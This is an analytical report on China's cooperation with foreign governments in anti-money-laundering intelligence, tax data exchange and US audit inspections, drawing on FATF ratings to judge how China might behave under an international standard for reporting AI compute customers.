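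Staying outside the Egmont Group limits mainland China's exchange of financial intelligence. Egmont's *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2013) recommends that FIUs exchange information without a separate agreement whenever possible, but CAMLMAC could do so only with FIUs that had signed a formal agreement with it. It had 63 such partners at the end of 2024. If it still requires an agreement, at least 119 of Egmont's 182 members cannot exchange information with it.

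In 2024, Egmont members also reported sending foreign authorities 106,736 disclosures that nobody had asked for, nearly five times the 22,625 requests they sent each other. The FATF's tables on China contain no count of such disclosures, and its assessors told China to make more of them. Unrequested disclosures matter for compute reporting because a foreign regulator can't ask about a suspicious customer it has never heard of.

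Taiwan's participation would become an issue for a compute standard almost immediately. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so other governments would want it in the system. Negotiators would need to settle its name and status before China signed. Otherwise, China might join the agreement but stay outside the network that carries the requests.

### More questions from China since 2016

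CAMLMAC sent 177 requests abroad in 2024, according to the People's Bank of China's annual anti-money-laundering report, *中国反洗钱报告2024*. That was 27% more than in 2023 and 22 times the number in 2016. The figures for 2022 come from the 2022 edition, *中国反洗钱报告2022*.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner FIUs | 52 (in 2018) | 61 | 63 |
| Received from abroad | 367 requests | 430 items from 31 countries and regions | 395 items from 29 countries and regions |
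| Requests CAMLMAC sent | 8 | Up 37% on 2021; number not given | 177 |
| Replies CAMLMAC received | Not given | Not given | 149 |
| Times CAMLMAC provided information | 312 | Not given | Not given |

China has acted on the FATF's advice to request more financial intelligence from other countries. It now sends about one request for every two items it receives, compared with one for every 46 requests it received in 2016. The comparison is approximate because the PBC's recent reports count "financial intelligence" from abroad, which probably includes information that other countries volunteered as well as their requests.

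Even 177 requests is not many for an economy of China's size. Egmont members sent each other 22,625 requests in 2024. If that total comes from the 139 members that answered the group's survey, they averaged about 163 each, and most of them represent far smaller economies.

The PBC's 2024 report gives the number of replies China received but not the number it sent. There is therefore no recent figure to compare with the 941, and outsiders cannot tell whether China has become more or less helpful since 2016. The next evaluation should help, since the FATF will again ask China's partners about their experience.

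The replies China received in 2024 equaled 84% of the requests it sent. In 2016, the information China provided equaled 85% of the requests it received. Both figures have the same weaknesses when used as response rates, and nearly half of China's replies in 2016 went to Macau and Hong Kong. Still, the figures suggest that every country leaves some requests unanswered, and that China's performance in its better years was not unusual.

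China seems to be sending more requests for the same reason as before. The PBC says the exchanges support efforts such as the pursuit of fugitives and stolen assets. That campaign brought back 1,597 people and RMB 18.3 billion in 2024, up from 891 people and RMB 6.7 billion in 2022. The more requests China sends, the more it stands to lose if other countries stop answering, so it has a stronger reason to answer theirs. But at least 34 of its 63 partners sent it nothing in 2024, perhaps because they had no questions or had stopped expecting useful answers.

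Domestic use of the same data has grown, while foreign demand has not. The PBC gave Chinese law enforcement 17,468 batches of financial intelligence in 2022 and 32,503 in 2024, but the number of items it received from abroad fell slightly over that period.

Cooperation with Hong Kong and Macau has also continued. CAMLMAC's *The 5th AML Exchange Meeting Between the Mainland, Hong Kong and Macao* describes a November 2024 meeting of nearly 70 officials from central banks, police forces, customs and other agencies. The PBC says it had restarted these meetings after a break.

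### Drug money and the United States

The United States wants China's help with money laundering mainly because of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Chinese underground banks launder money for Mexican drug cartels, partly by selling the cartels' dollars to Chinese citizens who want to get around Beijing's limits on moving money abroad. Enforcing those limits gives China its own reason to act against these networks, even though most of the victims of the drug trade are American.

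*AML Across Borders* (Doyle 2025), written for the compliance software company Fenergo, reports that the US Treasury and the People's Bank of China (PBC) agreed in April 2024 to set up a forum on money laundering. The PBC reports that it also discussed money laundering with the United States that year in two other groups, one on finance and one on drugs. It calls progress steady but does not give the number of cases, names or accounts that the two sides exchanged. These talks are evidence that China will discuss a shared problem with its main rival, but much weaker evidence that it hands over information about particular customers.

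Politics has interrupted this kind of cooperation before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended talks with Washington on drugs, cross-border crime and legal assistance in criminal cases. In November 2023, the two governments agreed to resume work on drugs. The People's Bank of China reported that it kept in touch with American agencies on money laundering during 2022, so technical contact may have continued after the suspension, but the report does not give dates.

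China suspended the drug talks even though it shares an interest in stopping the underground banks. China would probably suspend an exchange of compute customers' names more quickly, because it would expect the United States to put any name it supplied on an export blacklist.

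## Chinese limits on answering foreign requests and the tax and audit agreements

CAMLMAC can choose to answer a foreign FIU, but a Chinese bank or cloud company usually needs the government's approval to give information to foreign authorities. China has passed several laws since 2018 that impose this requirement. The government itself can still share the information, and in tax and auditing it has agreed to share much more than its anti-money-laundering record would suggest.

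### Who may answer a foreign authority

| Law | In force | Information covered | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law | October 2018 | Evidence and other help for foreign criminal cases | The responsible court, prosecutor, police, security or anti-corruption body |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | September 2021 | Data stored in China that a foreign court or law enforcement body wants | "Competent authorities", which the article does not name |
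| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | November 2021 | Personal information stored in mainland China, for the same foreign bodies | "Competent authorities", again without names |
| Revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, Article 50 | January 2025 | Customer and transaction records at financial institutions | Financial regulators receive the institution's report of the demand |

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018) was the first law to require approval before anyone could send criminal evidence out of China, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2019). Under the law, a foreign government sends a written request, with a Chinese translation, to the Ministry of Justice or another liaison office. A government that has no treaty with China sends its request through diplomatic channels and must promise to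 give China the same help. The liaison office checks the papers and passes them to the body that decides on the request.

That body can refuse if the conduct is not a crime in China, if Chinese authorities are already handling the same crime, or if the offense is political or purely military. The list of grounds ends with "other circumstances", so officials can refuse for almost any reason, though they must state one. They can also attach conditions, and the foreign government needs further permission to use the evidence in a different case. Under the general rules, officials should act promptly, but there is no set deadline. Another firm, Han Kun (2024), notes that the first implementing rules came in April 2024, five and a half years after the law.

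The Data Security Law is broader because it covers any data stored in China, whether or not anyone suspects a crime. According to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), it applies to organizations and individuals in China, including multinational companies. Under the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a company that gives data to a foreign authority without approval faces a fine of up to RMB 5 million in serious cases and can lose its business license. The maximum fine for a company that refuses to give data to the Chinese police is RMB 500,000.

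The Personal Information Protection Law repeats the ban for personal information. In DigiChina's *Translation*, Article 36 also requires state bodies to store such information on the mainland and carry out a security assessment before providing it abroad. However, Article 38 allows transfers under a treaty or international agreement, so China could make an exception for a particular exchange without changing the law.

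### When a foreign regulator writes to a Chinese bank

Suppose an American regulator writes to a bank in Shanghai and asks for the file on the small trading company whose registered owner is a retired schoolteacher. The revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, in the Chinese text published by the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, leads to roughly these steps:

1. The bank works out what kind of information the regulator wants. It may provide summary information about its own compliance or business after reporting the request to the Chinese authorities. A customer's file is not summary information.
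2. If China has no agreement or reciprocal arrangement that covers the demand, the bank must not send the file. It must promptly report the demand to its Chinese financial regulator.
3. The American regulator then has to ask a Chinese authority. The Ministry of Justice handles requests for criminal evidence, the securities regulator deals with its own counterparts, and an FIU can go to CAMLMAC.
4. If the Chinese authority agrees, it can get the file from the bank and pass on what it has decided to share. Any personal information must still meet the rules on exports.

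A bank that hands over the file anyway can be fined up to RMB 5 million in serious cases, plus one to five times any direct losses it causes. The managers responsible can be fined up to RMB 500,000 each.

Article 50 leaves some room for direct answers, because it bans only demands that ignore reciprocity and agreement between governments. Zheng, Yan and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, read it as allowing banks to cooperate with regulators in countries that have such an arrangement with China. They also say the authorities still need to clarify what counts as summary information and how banks should report requests. Until the authorities do so, a cautious bank will probably refuse in doubtful cases.

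A Chinese cloud company has no duties under Article 50, but the data security and personal information laws apply to it. Neither law has an exception for summary information. Their bans cover only data stored in China, so customer records in a Singapore data center would fall outside them. It is less clear whether a foreign compute regulator would count as a "law enforcement body." The Chinese term commonly includes administrative agencies, so the company would be wise to ask first.

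### Sovereignty and its critics

The Chinese government regards collecting evidence as an exercise of state power, which a foreign government may carry out in China only with China's consent. It also insists on reciprocity. Article 49 of the revised Anti-Money Laundering Law gives China a power similar to one it dislikes the United States using. Chinese authorities can ask for help from foreign banks that hold correspondent accounts (accounts that one bank keeps with another) in China, either on a reciprocal basis or after agreement with the foreign government. A foreign bank that refuses faces fines and possibly blacklisting.

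China also argues that foreign governments, especially the US government, apply their own laws too far beyond their borders. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes new rules of April 2026 against foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, the State Council's legal department works with other agencies to identify such measures. The Ministry of Commerce also issued its first blocking order against US sanctions. The April rules cover foreign court orders and regulatory demands as well as sanctions, as Zheng, Ying and colleagues explain, so an aggressive request for customer data could be listed as one of these measures.

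Like China, the European Union and the United States restrict direct answers to foreign requests. The European Union's data protection law does not recognize a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data unless an international agreement supports it. American law generally stops US providers from giving the content of customers' messages to foreign governments that have no special agreement with the United States.

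Foreign lawyers complain more about how the Chinese rules work in practice. Willkie (2018) called the 2018 law a "blocking statute" for criminal investigations and warned that asking for permission to cooperate could lead Chinese regulators to investigate the company. A company that does business in both China and the United States can also face orders from one country that it cannot obey without breaking the other's law. In 2019, an American judge held three Chinese banks in contempt for refusing to hand over records for an investigation into money laundering for North Korea. The banks argued that the United States should have asked the Chinese government for the records.

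US courts have found ways around the newer laws too. In *Cadence v. Syntronic* (2022), a judge held that the personal information law did not prevent disclosure, because it allows companies to handle data when they have a legal duty to. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* argues that the judge misread the law, since that exception removes the need for the individual's consent but not for government approval. It recommends sending requests through China's Ministry of Justice under the Hague Evidence Convention, which both countries have joined. But US courts often order disclosure even when it breaks foreign law, partly because they don't want to wait for a process that may not produce the evidence.

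Both sides have a reasonable case. Requiring requests to go through the government is fairly ordinary, but none of these Chinese provisions sets a deadline for the government to answer, and officials have wide discretion to refuse. The laws also can't explain CAMLMAC's thin replies between 2012 and 2016, because the first of them dates from 2018.

### Bank accounts and tax

Since September 2018, China has sent information about foreigners' bank accounts to other governments every year without waiting for them to ask. It does so under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed to catch people who hide money abroad from their tax authorities.

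When a French resident opens an account in Shanghai, the bank asks where the customer pays tax. It later reports the customer's name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number to China's tax authority, along with the account number, year-end balance, and income such as interest. The tax authority sends the data to France by the following September in a standard electronic format. If the account belongs to a company that mainly holds investments, the bank must also report who controls the company. China therefore routinely sends some ownership information, although CAMLMAC was slow to provide it.

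The weaknesses the FATF found in banks' ownership checks probably affect the tax data too. China does not seem to publish how many accounts it reports or how often its partners find mistakes.

China exchanges data with another government only if each has chosen the other. It now has dozens of such partners, which must keep the data confidential and can normally use it only for tax purposes. Hong Kong and Macau run their own exchanges. Taiwan is outside the multilateral agreement, so Beijing was able to join without the dispute over Taiwan that has probably kept China out of the Egmont Group.

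The tax system has its own peer reviews, run by the Global Forum. In 2013, the Forum gave 50 jurisdictions overall ratings for answering individual tax requests, and China was among the 18 rated "compliant". The rating is old and does not cover the automatic exchange that began later. Still, it is better than anything the FATF has said about China's cooperation, and it comes from roughly the same years as CAMLMAC's weak figures. One Chinese agency could evidently satisfy foreign partners while another often disappointed them.

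The United States does not take part in the Common Reporting Standard. Under its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, foreign banks must report American customers or face a tax on certain payments from the United States. China and the United States reached an agreement in substance on applying the law in 2014 but do not appear to have signed it. They can still make individual requests under their tax treaty. The United States' absence from the standard was its own choice rather than a Chinese refusal, but it means that the tax record contains almost no evidence about routine sharing with China's main rival.

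China also benefits a lot from the exchange. Wealthy Chinese hold money in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore, and the tax authority learns about accounts it would struggle to find by itself. In 2025, Chinese tax offices began publicizing cases in which they had collected tax on residents' undeclared foreign income. The data also helps Beijing see who has moved money abroad despite its currency controls.

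### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

A company that sells shares in the United States must have its accounts audited, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors wherever they are. For more than a decade, China restricted the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms on the mainland. Chinese officials said that audit work papers, the notes and documents behind an audit, might contain state secrets, and that foreign inspectors had no authority on Chinese soil. Since March 2020, China's securities law has also prohibited foreign regulators from investigating directly in China.

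The two sides had tried a milder arrangement in 2013, when they signed a memorandum that let the PCAOB request documents for its investigations. The PCAOB later said the cooperation was too limited and too slow. The memorandum did not cover regular inspections, and China faced few consequences for responding poorly.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if foreign authorities stopped the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. A year later, the PCAOB determined that the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing complete inspections. About 200 companies then faced a possible trading ban, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

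China agreed in August 2022 to admit inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. Compliance Week's *'A step in the process'* reports that PCAOB chair Erica Williams said they would see what they needed at any firm they chose, "with no loopholes and no exceptions." But China's securities regulator said the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. These differing accounts let each government tell its public that it had protected its principle.

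The PCAOB tested the agreement in Hong Kong that autumn. It chose KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong without consulting the Chinese government. PCAOB staff saw complete work papers, kept the information they needed and interviewed everyone they wanted to, according to TMTPost. In December, the board withdrew its earlier determinations. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the law with giving the board the leverage to obtain "complete access" for the first time.

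The inspectors also found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits covered by their first reports, in May 2023. Williams had warned, in a statement that Caproasia reprinted, that access was not "a clean bill of health". That November, the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals $7.9 million in total, according to its *All International Updates*. Inspectors would probably not have found so much if they had seen only harmless files.

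Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave reasons such as the cost of a US listing. But their departure left fewer sensitive files for American inspectors to request, which may have made it easier for China to offer full access to the rest.

Congress soon strengthened the threat by shortening the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The PCAOB can reconsider its view of China every year, so Beijing has to keep cooperating. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that in July 2025, on Williams's last day, the board revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. The PCAOB also published inspection reports dated December 2025 on a mainland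 firm and another in Hong Kong.

Penalties have become rarer. Worldwide, the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before Williams left and five afterward, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. In July 2026, it penalized another Hong Kong firm in its first enforcement order since January, according to Ho's *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*. The slowdown affected firms everywhere, so it probably reflects a change of leadership in Washington rather than China ending its cooperation.

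The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai in October 2026 and met the head of China's securities regulator in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to mainland China by a chair of the board since the agreement took effect. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards there. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the visit as part of an effort to sustain the agreement while Washington examines it more closely.

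China could still lose its reason to cooperate. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that two Republican lawmakers asked the SEC in July to limit Chinese military companies' access to US capital markets. Their objection is unrelated to audit papers. If the United States removed Chinese companies from its markets for other reasons, even good ones, Beijing would gain less by letting the inspectors in.

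### The conditions under which China shared

| | Financial intelligence | Tax data | Audit papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What China gets | Help with some investigations and fugitives | Yearly data on its residents' foreign accounts | US stock market access for its companies |
| Government channel | CAMLMAC and foreign FIUs | Tax authorities | Securities regulator and finance ministry |
| Who determines the content | CAMLMAC, case by case | Standard list of data | PCAOB, which chooses the firms and audits |
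| Cost of refusal | Criticism and perhaps fewer replies | Loss of incoming data, poor peer reviews | Trading ban |
| Result | Uneven and often thin replies | Yearly exchange since 2018, quality unknown | Full access in 2022, inspections still going on in 2026 |

Reciprocity seems to help when China values what it receives. FIUs also exchange information on a reciprocal basis, but for years CAMLMAC asked for so little that it had little to lose if other FIUs stopped answering. In the 2022 audit agreement, reciprocity was mostly a formality. China said the agreement gave both sides the right to inspect firms in the other's territory, but few American companies sell shares in China, so China has little use for that right. The reciprocal wording probably made the agreement easier to defend at home.

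All three arrangements use a government channel, so the channel can't explain why China shared more in two of them, but it appears to be necessary for any sharing. The three banks in the North Korea case refused to answer an American court directly even though they risked heavy fines, while audit firms opened their files once Chinese regulators had agreed.

A fixed format is useful but not essential. The tax standard has one, whereas the audit inspectors choose what to read. Under both arrangements, Chinese officials have much less freedom than CAMLMAC has to decide case by case how much a foreign government needs to know.

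The audit dispute is the best evidence that the consequences of refusing affect whether China cooperates. The same agencies on both sides reached an agreement in 2013 that produced little and another in 2022 that produced full inspections. The main difference was the threat of a trading ban. The PCAOB has an obvious interest in praising the law that gave it this power, and China also wanted foreign investment in 2022 because its economy was slowing. But China had held out for over a decade and gave way less than two years after the law passed, so the threat was probably decisive.

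China did not need such a threat to join the tax exchange. Other large economies would have pressured China if it had stayed out, but the information about its own taxpayers was probably attractive enough by itself. Either a large benefit or a large penalty may therefore be enough to get China to cooperate, provided that its government controls the channel for sharing information.

The tax and audit agreements show that China has given foreign governments sensitive information on a regular basis, and they suggest that its FATF record reflects weak incentives as well as reluctance. But two cases are limited evidence. Several conditions changed together in each case, so outsiders can't measure how much each one contributed. The sample is also favorable because China accepted both agreements.

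The subject matter was also fairly favorable to cooperation. Tax data mostly concerns individuals' savings, and the audit papers belong to companies that had chosen to sell shares in New York. Neither agreement required China to identify customers working for its military or security services.

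## How China's record compares and whether FATF ratings predict conduct

Much of what the FATF criticized in China is common in other countries. Few countries have convinced assessors that their banks and other businesses check customers well, or that officials can readily find out who owns a company. China's record on sharing information with other governments is more unusual.

### Common failings and Chinese ones

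FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) combines the results of 120 evaluations from the round that began in 2013. Of the countries evaluated, 97% were rated low or moderate on preventive measures, which include customer checks, and 91% were rated low or moderate on company ownership. FATF's own members, mostly large or rich economies, did little better. None reached "substantial" on preventive measures, and only 16% did on ownership.

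The country ratings below come from a FATF table (2025) and, for the United States, from FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016).

| | International cooperation | Supervision | Preventive measures | Company ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, 2019 | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| United States, 2016 | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
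| Canada, 2016 | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Low |
| Denmark, 2017 | Substantial | Low | Low | Moderate |
| France, 2022 | High | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Brazil, 2023 | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| FATF members rated high or substantial | 86% | 17% | 0% | 16% |

China received a low rating on ownership, as did the United States and Canada. It was also rated low on preventive measures, one grade below the usual result, along with only about 13% of members. Its rating on international cooperation was higher, at moderate, but further from the norm, because six in seven members did better. Even among countries outside the FATF, 42% were rated "substantial" or higher. China therefore compares worse with other countries on international cooperation than on domestic implementation.

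Several of the specific complaints about China are also common elsewhere. In a closer reading of 59 evaluations, the FATF found that penalties had little or no effect in 59% of cases. Most countries allowed nominee shareholders or directors, and only about a third of countries had suitable safeguards. Assessors viewed the legal assistance countries gave positively in 61% of the evaluations, but they viewed the requests countries made positively in only 34%, so China was not alone in asking for too little. Last-minute preparation is also common, as nearly two-thirds of countries had finished a national risk assessment within the year before their inspection.

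The United States and Australia have also been non-compliant on the three Recommendations that cover lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses. These professions lobby hard in many countries, so China's slowness to regulate them is fairly weak evidence of its attitude to international rules.

By late May 2026, FATF (2026) had published ratings from the current round for seven countries: Austria, Belgium, Italy, Latvia, Malaysia, Serbia and Singapore. Six were rated substantial on Outcome 3, which now covers both supervision of financial firms and those firms' own preventive measures. In the previous round, only 10% of countries did that well on supervision and 3% on preventive measures. The new definition moves the weakest businesses to a separate outcome, which probably explains much of the rise. Some of it may also reflect which countries went first, since AML Intelligence suggests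 that countries confident in their reforms go early.

Good ratings on international cooperation may have become harder to get. Austria and Belgium both fell from substantial to moderate, so another moderate rating for China would be less unusual than its last one. On ownership, three of the seven countries were rated high or substantial, so another low rating for China would look worse than its 2019 rating did at the time.

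### The American ownership register

The FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that the evaluation found a generally capable system with weaknesses in corporate transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside finance. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) lists ratings of high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and low on the other two, company ownership and the non-financial sector. None of the seven countries evaluated earlier had received a low rating.

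In 2016 FATF also gave the United States a low rating on company ownership, but the country later came close to fixing the problem. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and from January 2024 tens of millions of companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) records the resulting upgrade that March from non-compliant to largely compliant on R.24, the Recommendation on company ownership.

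A year later, FinCEN exempted about 99% of the companies that had been required to report, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that a final rule in August 2026 made the exemption for domestic companies permanent. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report, but they don't have to identify their American owners. FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies by then, and it plans to delete the information about Americans. The new evaluation rates R.24 partially compliant.

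China received the same rating on R.24 in 2022, though under an easier version of the Recommendation. Its rules are now stricter than the American ones, because most Chinese companies have to file ownership information or declare that they qualify for an exemption. Under a compute standard, a Chinese regulator might find it at least as hard to learn who owned a Delaware company that rented chips as an American regulator would for a company in Shanghai. The FATF found that American investigators can identify owners in complex cases, but an investigation takes too long for a routine customer check.

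The American case also shows how quickly a good technical rating can become outdated. A prediction of American conduct based on the 2024 upgrade would have been wrong within about a year. FinCEN removed the duty a year before the assessors arrived, whereas China introduced several new rules shortly before its own expected inspection. The Chinese government seems to care more than the American government about its next ratings, at least on this subject.

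### Experiments with invented customers

Assessors mostly learn about banks and company-formation firms by interviewing them and reading supervisors' findings. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman instead posed as customers, sending more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted a company and preferred to keep their identity confidential.

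They varied the emails at random to see what affected the firms' replies. Some of the consultants came from low-risk countries such as Norway. Others came from countries known for corruption and worked in government procurement, or had a background that suggested a link to terrorism. Some emails mentioned the FATF's rules, and some offered to pay extra to avoid them.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. Mentioning the rules made no clear difference, but offering money made firms less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms answered the corrupt-looking customers less often, but those that did answer were less likely to demand certified documents from them. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which was the most awkward result for the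 FATF.

FATF ratings on ownership point mildly in the other direction, with 16% of members rated effective compared with 7% of other countries. The comparison is loose because the ratings came later and also cover company registers and police access. The two kinds of evidence agree for the United States, where company-formation firms did badly in the experiment and the FATF rated ownership rules non-compliant in 2016.

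The experiment tracked email exchanges rather than completed sales, so some firms might have asked for documents later. A firm that never replied may have spotted the risk or just ignored a stranger. The experiment is also a poor guide to Chinese banks because it covered a different industry, one that China once stated in its risk assessment it did not have.

In a later experiment, *Banking Bad?*, the same researchers asked thousands of banks around the world to open accounts for companies with different levels of risk. The level of risk made little difference to how the banks responded. This is a problem for the FATF's approach of telling banks to concentrate on risky customers and giving credit to countries whose banks do. A bank may show an assessor a sensible risk policy that its sales staff don't follow.

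A regulator could run a similar test on cloud companies fairly cheaply by asking to rent many chips through a front company and seeing which providers asked for the owner's name. Foreign researchers would have trouble doing this in China without official permission, but the Chinese regulator could do it easily and show the results to assessors.

Denmark's case is some evidence in favor of the ratings. In August 2017, the FATF rated the country "low" for supervision and preventive measures. In September 2018, Danske Bank, the country's largest, published an investigation showing that about €200 billion had passed through its Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious. The ratings could not have identified the branch, and journalists had already reported parts of the story. Still, the assessors were right that Denmark, a rich country with a clean reputation, was supervising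 its banks poorly.

### What the ratings measure

Critics object more broadly that the FATF cannot tell whether any of this reduces crime. Ronald Pol argued in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness: assessing outcomes or ticking boxes?* (2018) that most of the "outcomes" in its methodology are activities or outputs. An assessor counts inspections, prosecutions and confiscated money, but a country could increase all three while criminals laundered as much as before. Pol (2020) estimated that authorities intercept only about 0.1% of criminal money worldwide, though that figure depends on very rough estimates of how much criminal money there is.

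In *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018), Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday found no credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, globally or in any one country, so nobody can measure success by a fall in the total. Evaluations up to then had made little serious use of data, although evaluators were trying harder in the newer ones. They argued that, without better analysis, a claim that one country's system is more effective than another's can be criticized as impressionistic or political.

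This objection matters less here than it does for the FATF. Predicting China's conduct under a compute standard requires knowing whether firms checked their customers and whether officials answered foreign requests, not whether the checks reduce crime. Pol says these are the activities the FATF counts. The complaint about weak data is more serious, because the Chinese government supplied most of the figures in China's evaluation.

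The FATF accepts part of the criticism. Its 2022 report says that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and do not focus on results. The FATF also claims credit for the rise in the share of countries with satisfactory laws, from 36% in 2012 to 76%. This is good evidence that evaluations lead to legislation, though some countries would have passed the laws anyway. Ratings for effectiveness were much lower. The average country was rated high or substantial on only 21% of outcomes, the average FATF member on 43%, and China on three of 11, or 27%.

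For the current round, the FATF shortened the cycle, told assessors to focus on each country's main risks, and began rating progress on a short list of recommended actions. FATF (2022) lists applying "sufficient peer pressure and accountability" among the purposes of follow-up. These changes should make the ratings more current and make it harder for a government to leave follow-up by changing only its laws, but they add no independent test of what banks do when assessors are not present.

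### The grey list

The FATF's main penalty is publicity. Its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list, names countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to a plan to fix them. A separate, harsher list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list in October 2026.

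The FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks make its grey list costly. The political scientist Julia Morse explains in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that foreign banks treat a listed country's banks and companies as riskier customers. They ask more questions, charge more, or move their business elsewhere. Local banks then press their own government to do what the FATF wants. Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing than unlisted countries, and that the effect was stronger where the economy depended more on foreign lending.

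Studies of capital flows mostly support Morse's account. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP in emerging and developing countries. Some of this very large effect may come from other troubles these countries had at the same time. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) studied FATF blacklisting and found no consistent effect on flows.

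Morse's evidence is mainly about laws, which governments can change faster than banks change their habits. Latvia changed more than its laws. It faced possible listing after a poor evaluation in 2018, and AML Intelligence reports that it replaced the heads of its main anti-money-laundering bodies and gave up banking for non-residents. Latvia avoided the list, and in 2026 it was rated high on company ownership. But it was also under pressure from the US Treasury, which had moved in February 2018 to cut ABLV, one of the country's largest banks, off from the American financial system. The bank collapsed within weeks.

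### How close China came to a listing review

In the fourth round, a country could face a listing review if another member or a regional body nominated it, if it stayed out of the regional bodies, or if it delayed publication of its evaluation. Poor ratings could also trigger a review in any of the four ways listed in the FATF's 2022 report. In the table, "failing" means partially compliant or non-compliant.

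| Trigger | Threshold | China, 2019 | Denmark, 2017 | United States, 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing technical ratings | 20 of 40 | 18 | 19 | 10 |
| Failing ratings among six basic Recommendations | 3 of 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcomes rated low or moderate, with at least two low | 9 of 11 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Outcomes rated low | 6 of 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

China missed two of the triggers for an FATF review by one rating each and the other two by two ratings each. The six basic Recommendations cover the money laundering offense (R.3), the terrorist financing offense (R.5), terrorist sanctions (R.6), customer due diligence (R.10), records (R.11) and suspicious-transaction reports (R.20). China failed on the laundering offense and on terrorist sanctions. A rating one grade lower on customer due diligence, where the FATF had three main criticisms, would have been enough for a review. A "moderate"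 rating on risk and coordination would also have been enough, and the "substantial" China received there was rather generous.

The think tank FDD was therefore not exaggerating much in 2019 when it said that China could plausibly be referred to the review group. But Denmark came even closer to referral on its technical ratings and just as close on two of the other triggers. A cooperative government that has neglected its banking rules can also come close to referral.

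Argentina, evaluated in 2024, had ten outcomes rated low or moderate but only one rated low, so it also avoided crossing the threshold by one rating. A country close to a threshold has a strong reason to press for one higher rating, and assessors may be reluctant to push a fellow member over it. A few near misses do not prove that this happened, but if it did, China's position just below the thresholds may reflect bargaining as much as the practices of Chinese banks.

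Crossing a threshold would not have put China on the grey list immediately, because a country normally had a year to make progress before the FATF decided whether to list it. Given its later re-ratings, China might well have avoided listing even if it had been reviewed. It now has only nine failing technical ratings, which would put it well below the first threshold. If the same thresholds applied in 2027, its effectiveness ratings would be the greater danger.

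### Listing a large country

FATF membership does not protect a country from the grey list. Iceland was on it from 2019 to 2020, Turkey from 2021 to 2024, and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. In October 2024, the FATF changed its criteria to make members a priority for review if their ratings are bad enough. Turkey and South Africa both belong to the G20, but their economies are far smaller than China's.

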